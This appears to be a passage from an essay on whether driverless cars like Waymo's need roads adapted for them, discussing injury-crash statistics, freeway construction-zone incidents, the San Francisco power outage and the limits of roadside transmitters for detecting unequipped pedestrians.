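Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it builds its cars "for the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails". Tesla's Elon Musk has similarly long argued that cameras and neural networks should be enough for driving, because people built roads for eyes and brains. A car that needs no special infrastructure can go to a new city without waiting for it to rebuild its junctions.

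Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The figures for crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, include:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 340 | 13 |
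| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 139 | 73 |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 38 | 6 |

The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where V2I messages should help most. Rear-end crashes fell least, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

By the end of June the distance had reached 270 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 82% for all injury crashes and 95% for those with serious injuries or deaths. The March figures imply only about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected. Chance could have kept the number that low if the true average were eight or nine, which would still be a reduction of more than 80%.

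The comparison has limits. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 or 90 million miles, so 270 million miles is too few to draw strong conclusions about deaths alone. The human average also includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone.

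Even so, this is strong evidence that cities don't have to rebuild their streets before driverless cars can injure fewer people than human drivers do. But the evidence is statistical, so it can't prove which images the cars will interpret correctly.

### Closed lanes

The record on freeways is worse. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company off the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate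 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. Roadworks are a good case for adapting the road, because a crew is already there putting out cones and signs. The crew could also switch on a transmitter that sends the outline of the closed area. A car with a receiver could then follow a simple rule to stay outside that outline, without having to interpret the cones.

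The crew would have to put the transmitter in the right place, enter the right lanes into it and keep it charged. If they forgot it, the car would still need to recognise the cones. Before lifting the ban, the state requires evidence that Waymo's cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, and a transmitter wouldn't remove that requirement.

### When the traffic lights went out

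On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), traffic signals and mobile phone networks failed.

A car that required a V2I message before entering a junction would have stopped at every unlit signal whose radio unit had no backup power. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote operators, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road for answers.

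SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The cars eventually drove on after 96% of these stops, leaving about 64 cases that may have needed someone to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count as 62 retrievals by its staff or tow trucks, plus two cars that emergency workers moved, but the city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

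One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. City staff had little time to write reports that evening, so there were probably more disruptions than the records show.

Waymo's cars did not need the traffic lights, but they still depended on a radio link to remote operators. The company had 70 of these operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That can be plenty when cars need help at different times, but a power cut leaves hundreds needing it at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

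ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that, as part of its remedy, Waymo can now message its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at unlit signals don't need to ask for help. This should shorten the queue, as long as the mobile network still works well enough to deliver the message.

### Roadside data as a second source

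Many engineers would give the car roadside data without making it depend on that data. The car could require both its camera and the roadside message to show green before it enters a junction. If each wrongly showed green once in 10,000 red lights, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 100 million. Independence is fairly plausible because the errors have different causes, such as low sun for the camera and a wrong clock for the message.

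For obstacles the rule is reversed, and the car should stop if either its onboard system or the roadside equipment reports one. A roadside message can then alert the car to an obstacle it hasn't detected, but can't make it ignore one it has. If the roadside equipment fails or sends nothing, the car is no less safe than it would be without the equipment, provided its designers haven't weakened the onboard system. The car will brake needlessly more often, because it responds to false alarms from both sources.

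San Francisco's emergency and fire departments have asked for something similar. They want Waymo's software to act directly on the "avoid the area" notices they already send to companies. On the evening of the power cut, the city sent two notices about the burning building, but a Waymo still blocked a street nearby. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to the change.

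### Who has to adapt

Some critics object to making people and cities adjust to the machines. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2018 that pedestrians should be asked to behave lawfully and considerately around driverless cars, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the cars were supposed to end traffic deaths by themselves, without everyone else having to be trained first. Robbins's worry that poorer drivers will be left with crumbling roads is a version of the same objection.

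According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, San Francisco officials told the hearing that removing stalled cars was not the city's responsibility and that emergency workers should stick to emergencies. Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point. Dispatchers and firefighters had to deal with the cars that night, so the city had adapted to them without deciding to.

The objection is weaker against changes that help everyone, such as clear cones and working traffic lights, which are good for human drivers too. It is strongest against a rule that would make walking safe only for people who carry the right equipment.

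### The unequipped road user

A car that has proved the light isn't red still has to check whether the junction is clear, because someone may be crossing late or another driver may have run a red light. An *unequipped road user* is any person, animal, vehicle or object on the road that carries no marker or transmitter.

Let O be the set of everything that is actually in the car's path and E the set of things there that report themselves. If all the reports are true, then

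E ⊆ O,

which means that everything reported is really there. To drive on safely, the car needs the opposite,

O ⊆ E,

which means that everything there has been reported. No number of true messages proves this. Signing the messages, sending them more often or spacing the codes further apart makes the first statement more reliable but has no effect on the second. Railways get the second statement for trains because metal wheels on the rails trigger the detector whether or not anyone on board cooperates. A child running after a ball triggers nothing.

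Fencing is the most convincing reply. If a fence keeps out everyone without equipment, O contains only equipped vehicles, and an inspector can check the fence, as with the platform walls on the Paris Métro. The closed lanes in San Diego worked this way for a few days. But freeways already ban pedestrians and still have construction crews, police officers, stranded drivers and ladders that have fallen off vans. A complete fence would defeat the purpose of an ordinary street.

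Roadside sensors can be used on an open street. A camera on a pole has a fixed view and can cover the space behind a parked van, which a car's own camera can't see. Because the background hardly changes, engineers could try the certified checkerboard device's rule and report anything that hides part of the empty road. But a street is rarely empty, and shadows, puddles and leaves also change the picture. Practical systems therefore use learned detectors to pick out people, since nobody can write a rule that defines what a person looks like.

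A second learned detector still helps, but less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. Suppose the car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the pole's misses one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in ten million. But if one pedestrian in 20,000 is so hard to see that both detectors fail, perhaps because of dark clothes on a wet night, the combined miss rate can't be lower than one in 20,000.

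The remaining option is to give everyone a transmitter, most likely in a phone, but a taxi relying on these signals would still miss some hazards. If 99% of pedestrians carried a working transmitter, a taxi that passed 1,000 people in a day would still pass about ten without one. In many streets, phones also can't locate themselves precisely enough to show whether their owner is on the pavement or a step into the road. Nor would the signals alert the taxi to dogs or fallen branches.

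Amazon's vests have the same weakness, but a warehouse manager can check that everyone on the floor is wearing one, while a city can't check every pedestrian for a transmitter. Even if a city made transmitters compulsory, a driverless car could hit someone whose battery had run out, and the car's operator might then argue that the pedestrian had broken the rules.
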